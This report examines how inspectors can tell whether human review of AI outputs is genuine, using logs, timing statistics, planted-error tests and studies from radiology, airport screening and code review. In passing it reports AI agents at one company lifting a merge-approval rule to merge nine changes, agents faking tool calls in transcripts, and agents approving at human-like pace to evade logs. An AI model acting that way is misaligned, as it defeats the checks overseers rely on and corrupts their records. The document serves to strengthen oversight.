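Event data recorded by machine, such as time on screen and documents opened, come closest to a record of the review itself. They are better evidence that a review didn't happen than that it did. If a caseworker never opened an applicant's payslips, they can't have checked the stated income against them, unless they saw the payslips elsewhere, such as on paper. If the payslips were on screen for two minutes, the caseworker may have read them or may have been away from the desk.

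| Record | Absent review | Late review | Inattentive review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies and training files | Look normal | Look normal | Look normal |
| Named assignments | Expose it if the reviewer was on leave | Look normal | Look normal |
| Approval log | Exposes missing approvals, but not those that a script or agent submitted at a plausible pace | Exposes it if the log also gives the time the decision took effect | Looks normal in each case, though the overall pattern may be suspicious |
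| Written reasons | May contain copied text or facts from another case | May mention later events | Usually look normal |
| Event data | Expose it if the account opened nothing | Expose it through the times | Expose it only if the reviewer skipped an essential document |

### Absent and late reviews

An approval log easily reveals a script that approves every application at midnight, but not one that waits 60 to 90 seconds between approvals during office hours. Event data would expose the second script if it never opened a document. An AI agent is harder to detect because it can open the documents too. The inspector then needs to know whether a person or software was using the account, and the deployer has to set up a way to tell them apart in advance. Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and counting only approvals from accounts that no agent can use.

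A missing review record doesn't prove that nobody checked the work. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Only agents had reviewed another 23%, and people had visibly taken part in only 16%. But a programmer who asks an agent for a change may read the result before submitting it, which would leave no record. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests written jointly by people and AI received no outside review or comment, and suggests that many of these were for easy tasks.

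Late reviews are the easiest to find. Manji wrote a program that uses GitHub's records to check whether each merge already had a valid approval and a passed test. In the team's first five days under its rule, 18 of 59 merges failed the check. Fourteen of them got approval only after the merge, and four never got it. An inspector at the housing office could similarly compare the time of each approval with the time the letter went out. The times have to come from a computer that the reviewers don't control. Otherwise, the reviewers could backdate approvals, as auditors at Deloitte Canada did.

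The program also checks that the approval was for the version that merged. Between 28 September and 16 October, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals because the code had changed since the reviewer approved it. The housing office could have the same problem if its system recalculated a recommendation after the caseworker had approved it. If the log contained only the application number, an inspector couldn't tell from it that nobody had approved the new recommendation.

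### Numerical signs of inattention

Even when every entry looks normal, an inspector can look for patterns across many decisions. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* recommends checking rejection rates, the reasons for rejections and the time spent on reviews, among other things. Each of these can look bad for an innocent reason.

Records of the time spent on each decision could show that a reviewer approved a 20-page application in four seconds, which is too short to read it. But the reviewer may have read it earlier, or may have only needed to check one changed figure. An engineer at Bashi AI told Manji that approving a pull request again after a routine update took "close to zero effort" because the proposed change was still the same. Of the 106 cancelled approvals, 29 followed updates of this kind.

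Work that is approved quickly can still be closely reviewed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests written by agents merged faster on average than those written by people, yet for four of the five agents studied, they also drew more comments. But comments don't prove human attention, since *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* found that agents wrote about 72% of the review comments in its data. Comparing review time with difficulty may be more useful. A caseworker who spends about 70 seconds on every application, whether it has two pages or forty, is probably not reading the long ones.

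A low override rate can mean an inattentive reviewer or an accurate system, as at the Polish job centres. If the system is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and the reviewer catches a share *c* of its errors and never changes a correct output, the override rate is *e* × *c*. A reviewer who catches one error in five, working with a system that is wrong 3% of the time, has an override rate of 0.6%. A reviewer who catches every error of a system that is wrong 0.3% of the time has a rate of 0.3%. The better reviewer has the lower rate, so an inspector who doesn't know *e* can't tell from the rates alone who is better.

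The inspector can learn more by comparing caseworkers who receive random cases from the same system, because *e* is then about the same for all of them. If the others override 2% of recommendations, an equally careful colleague who handles 400 cases a day would have a day with no overrides only about once in 3,000 days. A caseworker who has no overrides day after day is either missing errors or leaving them uncorrected. The comparison fails if all the caseworkers are equally inattentive.

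The rate also depends on what counts as an override. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) proposes a standard record that contains the original output, the reviewer's changes, the reason and the time. The record also shows whether the reviewer only improved how a decision was expressed or replaced the decision. Without this distinction, a caseworker who rewords every refusal letter would have a very high override rate, even if they never checked anyone's income.

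A caseworker who gives the same sentence as the reason for 300 refusals may be pasting it without thinking, or may have checked each case, since many applicants do earn too much and the office may require standard wording. A reason that doesn't fit the case, such as "income above limit" for an applicant with no income, is more suspicious.

On 14 October, an engineer at Bashi AI approved eight pull requests in ten minutes. All eight were parts of one redesign, so it made sense to consider them together, and the engineer could have read them earlier in the day. Event data from before the approvals, if the company kept any, would help show whether the engineer had done so.

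An inspector can use the number of decisions per reviewer per day to do the same capacity calculation for a caseworker as for the partner at BF Borgers. A high count may have an innocent explanation, such as most cases being simple or colleagues preparing them.

### When AI produces more than people can review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines code review at a software company that set out to double its engineers' output with AI. It covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

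The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. A typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

The usual signs of bad code did not clearly increase, although this looks like a shift towards reviewing in name only. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and there was no clear rise in quick fixes. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught the errors, or the silent approvals were for changes that needed no comment. He and colleagues treat the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that their measures miss many defects and any damage that builds up slowly. An inspector with the same records could establish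 that reviewers wrote less about each change, but could not tell how much of it they had read.

At the AI companies themselves, the increase in code has been much larger. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, reports from Anthropic's share prospectus that the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Suppose that an engineer in 2024 spent an hour a day reviewing colleagues' code, and that the number of reviewers has grown in step with the number of engineers. Reviewing all the new code at the same speed would take 45 hours a day. If engineers still spend only an hour on it, code that would have received an hour of attention in 2024 now receives

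3,600 / 45 = 80 seconds.

The one-hour starting figure is an assumption. Changing it wouldn't affect the 45-fold reduction, but changing what Anthropic counts as a contribution could. Montoro notes that the prospectus doesn't define the term or state how much of the code goes into use without human changes. Anthropic also uses Claude to review code.

According to Manji, Anthropic has reported merging over 30,000 changes a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing 30,000 changes would take 5,000 hours, a full working day for 625 people. This makes it very unlikely that engineers still read every line as they did in 2024, but it doesn't prove that their reviews are nominal. Anthropic doesn't claim that they read every line, and Manji says the company has described them as reviewing the intent of a change instead. An inspector therefore has to know what the company means by an approval before judging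 whether a reviewer had enough time. Manji recommends that teams write down what an approval means.

### How many files an inspector has to read

Suppose that a share *q* of decisions had nominal review, and that an inspector who reads the file on such a decision recognises the problem with probability *d*. A randomly chosen file then leads to a discovery with probability *qd*. If the files are independent of one another, the chance of at least one discovery in *n* files is

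1 − (1 − *qd*)^*n*.

If 10% of reviews were nominal and the inspector reads 60 files, the chance of at least one discovery is about 84% when *d* is 0.3 but only 11% when *d* is 0.02. To raise that chance to 95%, the inspector would have to read 99 files at the higher value of *d* and about 1,500 at the lower. These inputs are illustrative. The higher value might suit reviews done by a careless script, and the lower one might suit inattentive reviews with complete records.

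A clean result can therefore be weak evidence that oversight is real. With *d* at 0.02, an inspector who read 60 files would have about a 30% chance of finding nothing even if every review in the office was nominal. If nominal and real reviews leave identical records, *d* is zero and reading more files will not help the inspector tell them apart.

Inspectors also make mistakes in the other direction. Suppose they wrongly flag 2% of real reviews as nominal.

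| Housing office | Chance of at least one flag in 60 files | Average number of flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reviews real | 70% | 1.2 | 0% |
| 10% nominal, *d* = 0.02 | 70% | 1.2 | 10% |
| 10% nominal, *d* = 0.3 | 95% | 2.9 | 63% |

In the first two rows, the inspector is as likely to flag a real review as a nominal one, so the flags are worthless for telling whether the office has a problem. Even in the third row, more than a third of the flags would be on reviews that a caseworker had done properly. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend that auditors whose performance has been measured report their rate of false flags alongside their detection rate, since an auditor could detect every fault by flagging everything.

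An inspector can raise the chance of discovering a nominal review by choosing files well. If half of the fastest approvals were nominal, reading 60 of them would raise that chance from 11% to 45%, even with *d* at 0.02. Taking files from many caseworkers also helps. If one caseworker in ten did all the nominal reviews and the inspector took files from only two caseworkers, the sample would have an 80% chance of containing no nominal reviews.

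### Reasons written by AI

Some deployers ask reviewers to explain their decision only when they disagree with the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends requiring a written reason for agreement as well. This would once have made careless approval more work, but reviewers can now have a language model write the reason in seconds.

Each of the eight approvals at Bashi AI on 14 October came with a written review of 459 to 870 characters. The engineer told Manji that AI agents read the code, run the tests and draft such reviews, and that the engineer then checks the findings and decides what to post. That may be good oversight, but an engineer who posted the drafts unread could leave the same text.

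Specific detail, such as the date on a delivery slip, used to be harder to fake. But an AI model with access to an applicant's file can cite the date and amount on a payslip even if the caseworker never opens it, and an inspector who checks those details against the payslip will probably find them correct. Identical wording will also become a less useful sign, because a model can phrase each reason differently.

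Reasons are still useful evidence if they contain information from outside the system. Both of Manji's engineers said their reviews mattered when they tested a change against something other than the code in front of them. One found a test that failed three times out of five when run locally, although the automated check had passed. At the housing office, a caseworker might phone an employer about an unclear payslip, and the office's phone records could confirm the call. Few cases will need a call, though, so the absence of one doesn't show that the review was inadequate.

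Reading the reasons can also uncover problems that don't appear in the approval log. The same engineer approved two pull requests on the condition that someone fix a misleading figure. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and both were merged before anyone had fixed the figure. The engineer had paid attention, but the oversight didn't prevent the error.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also suggests making reviewers form their own judgment before they see the AI's recommendation. If the software saved that judgment with a timestamp, an inspector could see how often the reviewer had agreed with the AI independently and how often they had changed their mind. Each case would take longer, and a reviewer could still ask another AI for the initial judgment.

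### Who controls the log

All of these records are useful only if they were accurate when made and nobody has altered them since. At Bashi AI, the agents worked through an account that could change the approval rule. On 25 September, one agent session extended the rule to administrators. About an hour later, another session lifted it, and that session and its helper agents merged nine pull requests before restoring it. The company's GitHub subscription did not include the audit log, so Manji had to reconstruct what happened from the company's change log and the agents' transcripts.

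A log can also be wrong by accident. On 1 October, a script at Bashi AI read the wrong status and recorded four merges as having passed their tests. Three had failed, and the fourth was merged before any test had started.

Agents' own transcripts are not fully reliable either. Kainan and Hershman cite an independent review of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The review found faked tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Kainan and Hershman recommend storing logs where the agent can't reach them and blocking any change that has no record.

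Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that the AI Act's logging rule doesn't require logs to be tamper-evident. A log with an outside witness scores 2 out of 3 on their scale, but the deployer can still enter false data at the start. The top grade therefore requires a protected computing environment that can prove which software produced the record. This would stop the deployer from inventing log entries, but a caseworker could still click without reading.

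A record can be genuine and still incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that checked 3,413 public web addresses and had to exclude 82 because it might have read only part of the page. In 74 of those cases, the software had stopped reading exactly at its size limit. A digital signature on such a record would be valid, but the record would cover only the beginning of the page. The housing office could likewise have a complete and accurate log of approvals made in its main program but no record of those made through a bulk-approval tool. Ghanem and Al-Bander want each important record to include a statement of whether it is complete, which cases it was meant to cover, and which it left out and why.

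Janssen predicts that larger logs will bring diminishing returns unless they also record relations between events, such as who had the authority to stop a decision at the time. Nobody has tested this prediction yet.

### Grading the inspector

An inspector facing 100,000 approvals will probably use AI to read them. If that AI comes from the same family of models as the housing office's system, it may rate the same wrong refusals as reasonable. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore grade an audit on how much technology the auditor shares with the system under audit, as well as on the auditor's independence and the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because a failure on any one alone can produce a false result.

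Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate this with a mathematical model of audits of an AI agent. In one version, an external firm uses AI from the same family as the agent and has tamper-evident records. For most kinds of fault, its audit finds and reports only 8.9% of what the agent missed. An internal team that uses different technology and the best grade of evidence finds and reports at least 51.6% for every kind of fault. These percentages follow from values the two assumed, not from real audits, and the model leaves out whatever human auditors would find by themselves. The model still gives a reason to ask outside auditors which AI tools they use.

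ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the organisations that certify companies' management of AI under ISO/IEC 42001. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, it covers the certifier's impartiality but not whether the certifier shares AI components with the company, or whether the company could have altered the evidence. A certifier with no financial conflict of interest could therefore comply while using the same AI model as the company and relying on logs that the company can rewrite. Ghanem and Al-Bander find similar gaps in the UK government's AI Risk Management Toolkit of September 2026, which calls for independent testing and logging in public bodies but doesn't specify how independent the testers must be or require tamper-evident logs.

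*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes AI Assurance Levels, which auditors would use to report how confident they are in a conclusion and which kinds of error they could not rule out. The proposal concerns safety and security at leading AI companies, but an inspector of the housing office could use the same idea. After checking only a tamper-evident approval log, the inspector could report high confidence that an approval from a caseworker's account preceded every refusal letter, but would have to report little or no confidence that the caseworkers had read the applications.

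## Tests that do not rely on the overseer's own records

If an inspector can't tell from a log whether caseworkers read the applications they approve, the inspector can test the caseworkers instead. There are five kinds of check, and each produces evidence that the caseworkers did not record themselves.

| Check | What it measures | Main cost | How people can game it, or how it can do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
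| Re-performance: doing a sample of the reviewed work again, independently | Errors that remain after review | Skilled time, mostly spent on cases with no error | The second reviewer may make the same mistakes as the first |
| Planted-error test: inserting known errors into the work | The share of errors a reviewer catches | Preparing realistic errors and removing those the reviewer misses | Reviewers may recognise the plants or reject everything; a missed plant may hurt a real applicant |
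| Unannounced observation | Whether the reviewer opens the case and follows the procedure | Visits by inspectors | Reviewers may behave better until the visitor leaves; watching is intrusive |
| Interview about a specific decision | Whether the reviewer can explain it | Time for inspector and reviewer | Employers may coach staff; careful reviewers may forget |
| Protected reporting by staff | Practices that colleagues have seen | A safe channel and investigations | Managers may retaliate; accusations may be false |

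### The Gujarat trial

The strongest evidence for independent checks comes from a trial of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there with a high potential to pollute must hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator. Before the trial, auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), which was less than the cost of taking the measurements properly.

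*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial of a different system. With the regulator's help, the researchers randomly chose about half of the 473 plants that needed such an audit in two industrial regions and put them under new rules. They assigned auditors to those plants at random, so a plant could not shop for a lenient one. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover real measurements. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a repeat visit but got no warning of one. In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements also earned more.

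Near the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated measurements at plants under the old system. There, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance with a pollution limit. The results were especially stark for suspended particles, an air pollutant.

| Readings for suspended particles | Auditors' reports | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Old system: within the limit | 93% | 41% |
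| Old system: just within it (75–100% of the limit) | 73% | 19% |
| New rules: just within it | 39% | 14% |

An inspector who read only the auditors' reports could have noticed that many readings fell just under the limit. But plants might have been aiming for that level to save money on cleaning their emissions, and only the repeat measurements ruled this out.

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Better auditors can't explain the difference, because audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at plants under the new rules.

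Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, though the researchers think those readings were genuine. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, so plants slightly over the limit risked less from an honest report.

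Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the costs at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. They can't separate the effect of the repeat measurements from that of the other changes, because each plant got all the changes together. There are hints that checking mattered by itself. Auditors who had recently had a reading checked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised someone might check there too. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began. In 2015 the regulator issued guidelines that require random assignment, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

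The AI companies that signed the White House accord will choose their own auditors, as the Gujarat plants did, but a regulator could assign and pay the auditors instead. Repeat measurement is harder to apply to human oversight, because two careful caseworkers may disagree about whether an applicant qualifies for rent support, while two technicians with the same instrument should get similar readings from a chimney.

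### Doing the work again

To re-perform caseworkers' reviews, an expert would decide a random sample of applications without seeing the recommendation or the caseworker's decision, and then compare the results. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a related measure in which AI companies would record whether a person reviewed each piece of AI-generated research work, what defects came to light, how serious they were, and whether anyone found them during the review or only later. This takes less work than repeating the reviews, but it misses defects that nobody discovers.

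Re-performance takes a lot of time because most of the work contains no error. If the housing office's system is wrong in 3% of cases, the expert would have to redo about 667 applications to find 20 errors (20 / 0.03). At 20 minutes each, that would take about 222 hours.

The expert can also be wrong. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 22 readers re-examined 8,732 cases that the first two opinions had left unsettled. They correctly overruled many of an AI tool's false alarms, but also overruled it on some women who later turned out to have cancer. The researchers knew this only because they had long-term follow-up on every woman. Without it, a second expert who agreed with the first would have made those wrong decisions look right.

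### Planted errors

A planted-error test needs far fewer cases, because the inspector knows where the errors are. Suppose an inspector puts 20 wrong recommendations among a caseworker's 400 for the day, and the caseworker approves them all. If the caseworker catches a share *c* of such errors, independently of one another, the chance of missing all 20 is (1 − *c*)²⁰. The 95% upper bound on *c* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

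*c* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%.

If a caseworker misses all 20 errors, the inspector can be fairly confident that the caseworker lets through at least 86% of errors like these, because someone who catches more than 14% would miss all 20 less than one time in 20. A middling result is less informative. If the caseworker catches 10 of the 20, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%.

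An attentive reviewer can still miss an error. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained an image of a gorilla 48 times larger than the average nodule, and about 83% of the radiologists missed it because they were concentrating on something else. A caseworker carefully checking incomes might similarly overlook a forged signature. According to Gaube and colleagues, effective oversight depends partly on whether errors can be detected, so an inspector should first confirm that a careful person could find each planted error from what is on the screen.

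Airports have long tested working staff this way. Software called threat image projection inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. When the screener presses a button to report something suspicious, the software reveals whether it had planted an image.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores on these images with their results in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to take real forbidden items through security in their bags. Screeners found the item in 79% of these tests. Those who scored one standard deviation better on the planted images had about 1.5 times the odds of finding a real item, which would raise a 79% chance to roughly 85%.

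The planted images therefore measure real skill, but imperfectly. Screeners found them more often than real items, and earlier research at another airport judged about a third of such images unrealistic. Scores rose over the four years, either because screeners improved or because they began to recognise the images. The data did not include each screener's false alarms, so a screener who pressed the button for every bag would have had a perfect score. For the same reason, an inspector at the housing office would also have to count how many correct recommendations a caseworker rejects.

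Ranking reviewers fairly takes more planted cases than exposing one who reads nothing. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 images per screener were enough for rough comparisons. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for anyone, meaning that at least 80% of the variation in scores comes from real differences between people. Reaching that level took 214 images on average. If 2.9% of a caseworker's 400 daily cases were planted, the same rate as at the airport, the caseworker would see about 12 planted cases a day and reach 214 in just under four working weeks. At 72 seconds each, the planted cases would take 14 minutes a day.

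Covert tests are slower, but they test the whole checkpoint, including hand searches. Air & Space's *Airport Security* reports that nearly half of the bags containing a forbidden item got through in covert inspections at Frankfurt airport. A log of screened bags would have looked normal on those days. The magazine also reports that the results of US tests are classified.

TSA's *Covert Testing* says that the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses inert bombs and never asks passengers to take part. A housing office would need precautions too. If a caseworker approved a planted refusal of a real application, someone would have to stop the refusal letter from going out. Invented applicants are safer, but their files have to look real, and the office must keep those files out of the system's training data.

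### Reviewers given wrong AI advice

Researchers have run similar tests on people who work with AI, mostly in medicine. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the UK's public breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they examined the same mammograms with a commercial AI product that marks suspicious areas. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed. On those, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

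The readers were more easily misled by a missing mark than by a false one. In 14 other cases, the AI had marked an area as suspicious when there was no cancer. Readers cleared 39% of these with the AI, compared with 21% without it. An inspector who planted only false alarms could therefore badly overestimate how many errors reviewers catch.

Ten readers are a small sample, and all of them used the AI in the second round. Hall (2026) notes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that they also had little experience with such tools. The researchers urge caution, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

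An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found an even larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had prepared them. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
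|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Other studies found less deference. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans, some with false AI findings. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans with false findings as unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it. The very experienced readers' rate stayed at 63%. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and 9.6 points among students.

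Reviewers can also assess a case correctly and still follow the AI. In a simulation reported in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists saw wrong AI estimates of cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly, they changed their recommendation for the patient to match the AI. An inspector who read only their assessments would have thought they had judged independently.

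AI agents that do longer tasks raise the same problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six programming tasks each with an AI coding agent. In two of the six, the code contained a defect but passed the automatic checks. Participants fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 attempts (39%), even though the researchers had warned them that the checks covered only basic functions. The rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so comparing two reviewers is fair only if their planted errors are equally difficult.

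None of these experiments measures how often reviewers miss errors in ordinary work. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study in which the AI was wrong 30% of the time, far more often than a deployed system would be. Reviewers who see so many errors may become suspicious and catch more than usual. But they may also take less care in an experiment because no patient will suffer.

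The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) suggests in *Human review* that organisations test reviewers in live use through "mystery shopping exercises", in which they give reviewers deliberately misleading information. These exercises are optional, and the measures the ICO expects are mostly records and working conditions, such as a log of overrides and a manageable caseload. The guidance describes giving the misleading information when the reviewer disagrees with the AI, which would test whether reviewers stand by their judgment but not whether they notice errors. Airport screening is still the clearest example of routinely planting errors to check people at work.

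### When the reviewer expects a test

Suppose a caseworker must catch at least 14 of 20 planted errors to pass a test. An attentive caseworker who catches 80% of errors will pass about 91% of the time. A colleague who usually clicks through without reading, but reads carefully on the day of an announced test, will do equally well. Passing therefore shows only that the person can do the job, and doesn't help the inspector tell which of the two was tested. In a surprise test, the colleague might catch 5% of the errors and would almost never pass.

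Failing an announced test is stronger evidence, because the caseworker missed the errors while presumably trying to find them. It still doesn't show whether the caseworker lacked skill or time.

Participants in the programming experiment did better once they had reason to expect defects. They fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the next three, after the researchers had shown them their results. Practice may explain some of the improvement. The alertness may also not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is only suggestive.

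Screeners at the airport knew that the software was testing them, but not on which bags, so they could not easily save their attention for the test unless the planted images looked different from real threats. Planting images also makes threats more common, and people overlook rare things more often than common ones, so screeners would probably find fewer real weapons if the airport stopped. Similarly, an inspector who plants errors for one week may measure a higher catch rate than the office normally achieves.

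Planted errors can also create false confidence. Screeners who only ever see planted weapons may assume a bag is safe once the software indicates that it has planted nothing. Buser and colleagues therefore recommend frequent covert tests as well.

### Watching and questioning reviewers

An inspector who arrives unannounced might find a script approving cases or a caseworker approving them in batches. Inattention is much harder to see. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded participants' eye movements and heart activity, and neither reliably distinguished the tasks in which people fixed a defect from those in which they missed it. Participants spent 62% of the time not typing when they succeeded, compared with 43% when they failed, so an observer might have mistaken the more careful work for idleness.

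In the mammogram study, when the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' eyes settled on 0.44 points a second, down from 0.47 without AI. The readers missed about twice as many of these cancers with AI as without it, but a supervisor in the room could not have noticed such a small change in their eye movements.

Inspectors can also choose a recent decision and ask the caseworker what was in the application and why it qualified. A caseworker who never opened the application will struggle to answer, but so may one who read it carefully along with 399 others. Inspectors therefore have to ask soon after the decision and about several cases.

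General questions about care are less useful. Participants in the programming experiment rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks (79%) in which they had missed the defect. Questions that compare one case with another may work better. Sixteen participants fixed one of their two hidden defects and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on the task they got right. But these participants had no reason to lie, while a caseworker who fears for their job does, and an employer can coach staff, as KPMG did.

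Interviews with managers can reveal how a process works. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*, the ICO spoke with 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were probably making decisions without meaningful human involvement. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives the example of a hiring manager who weighs a successful candidate's score, profile and answers but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low automated score. Both files could contain the manager's name, so the name alone would not show this difference.

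### Reports from staff

Colleagues may know things that no test would uncover, such as a manager's order to stop overruling the system. Their reports take little effort to collect, but investigating them takes more. A partner's report exposed the backdating at Deloitte Canada. Staff may keep quiet, though, if their complaint would go to the manager it is about. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of it. A report can also be mistaken or malicious, so it is a better reason to test a reviewer than to punish one.

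Inattentive review is difficult for colleagues to report because often only the reviewer knows about it. An anonymous survey could help if it also protects people who answer truthfully. Suppose an inspector asks 100 caseworkers whether they approved any application unread last week. Each first rolls a die in private, answers "yes" on a six whatever the truth, and answers honestly otherwise. If a share *p* really did approve one unread, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/6 + (5/6)*p*. If 50 people answer "yes",

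*p* = (0.50 − 1/6) / (5/6) = 40%,

with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. No single "yes" incriminates anyone. Some caseworkers may still lie, and the inspector learns how common the practice is but not who does it.

### Using records to choose where to test

Testing everyone is expensive, but testers can use records to choose where they are most likely to find problems. The Gujarat researchers also studied inspecting plants more often. This modestly improved compliance, but inspectors had to visit many additional plants to get a few to clean up, according to a summary on the grants website Grantome.

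Suppose that ten of the housing office's 100 caseworkers approve everything unread, and the inspector can test only ten people. A random sample would include one of them on average. If five of them are among the ten fastest reviewers in the approval log, testing the ten fastest would catch those five. The inspector should still choose some caseworkers at random. Otherwise, anyone who waits a minute before each click could avoid being tested, and the inspector couldn't estimate how many caseworkers in the whole office approve cases unread.

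Testing the AI separately also makes the log more useful. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser recommends that hospitals regularly test their AI on cases representative of their own patients. A similar test at the housing office would give the inspector the system's error rate, which the inspector needs to interpret a caseworker's override rate. Decisions overturned on appeal can help the inspector design planted cases that resemble the system's real mistakes.

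Tests can't replace records of past decisions. If a caseworker fails a test in December, the office has a reason to reopen refusals from March, but it needs the March files to find the applicants and decide their cases again.
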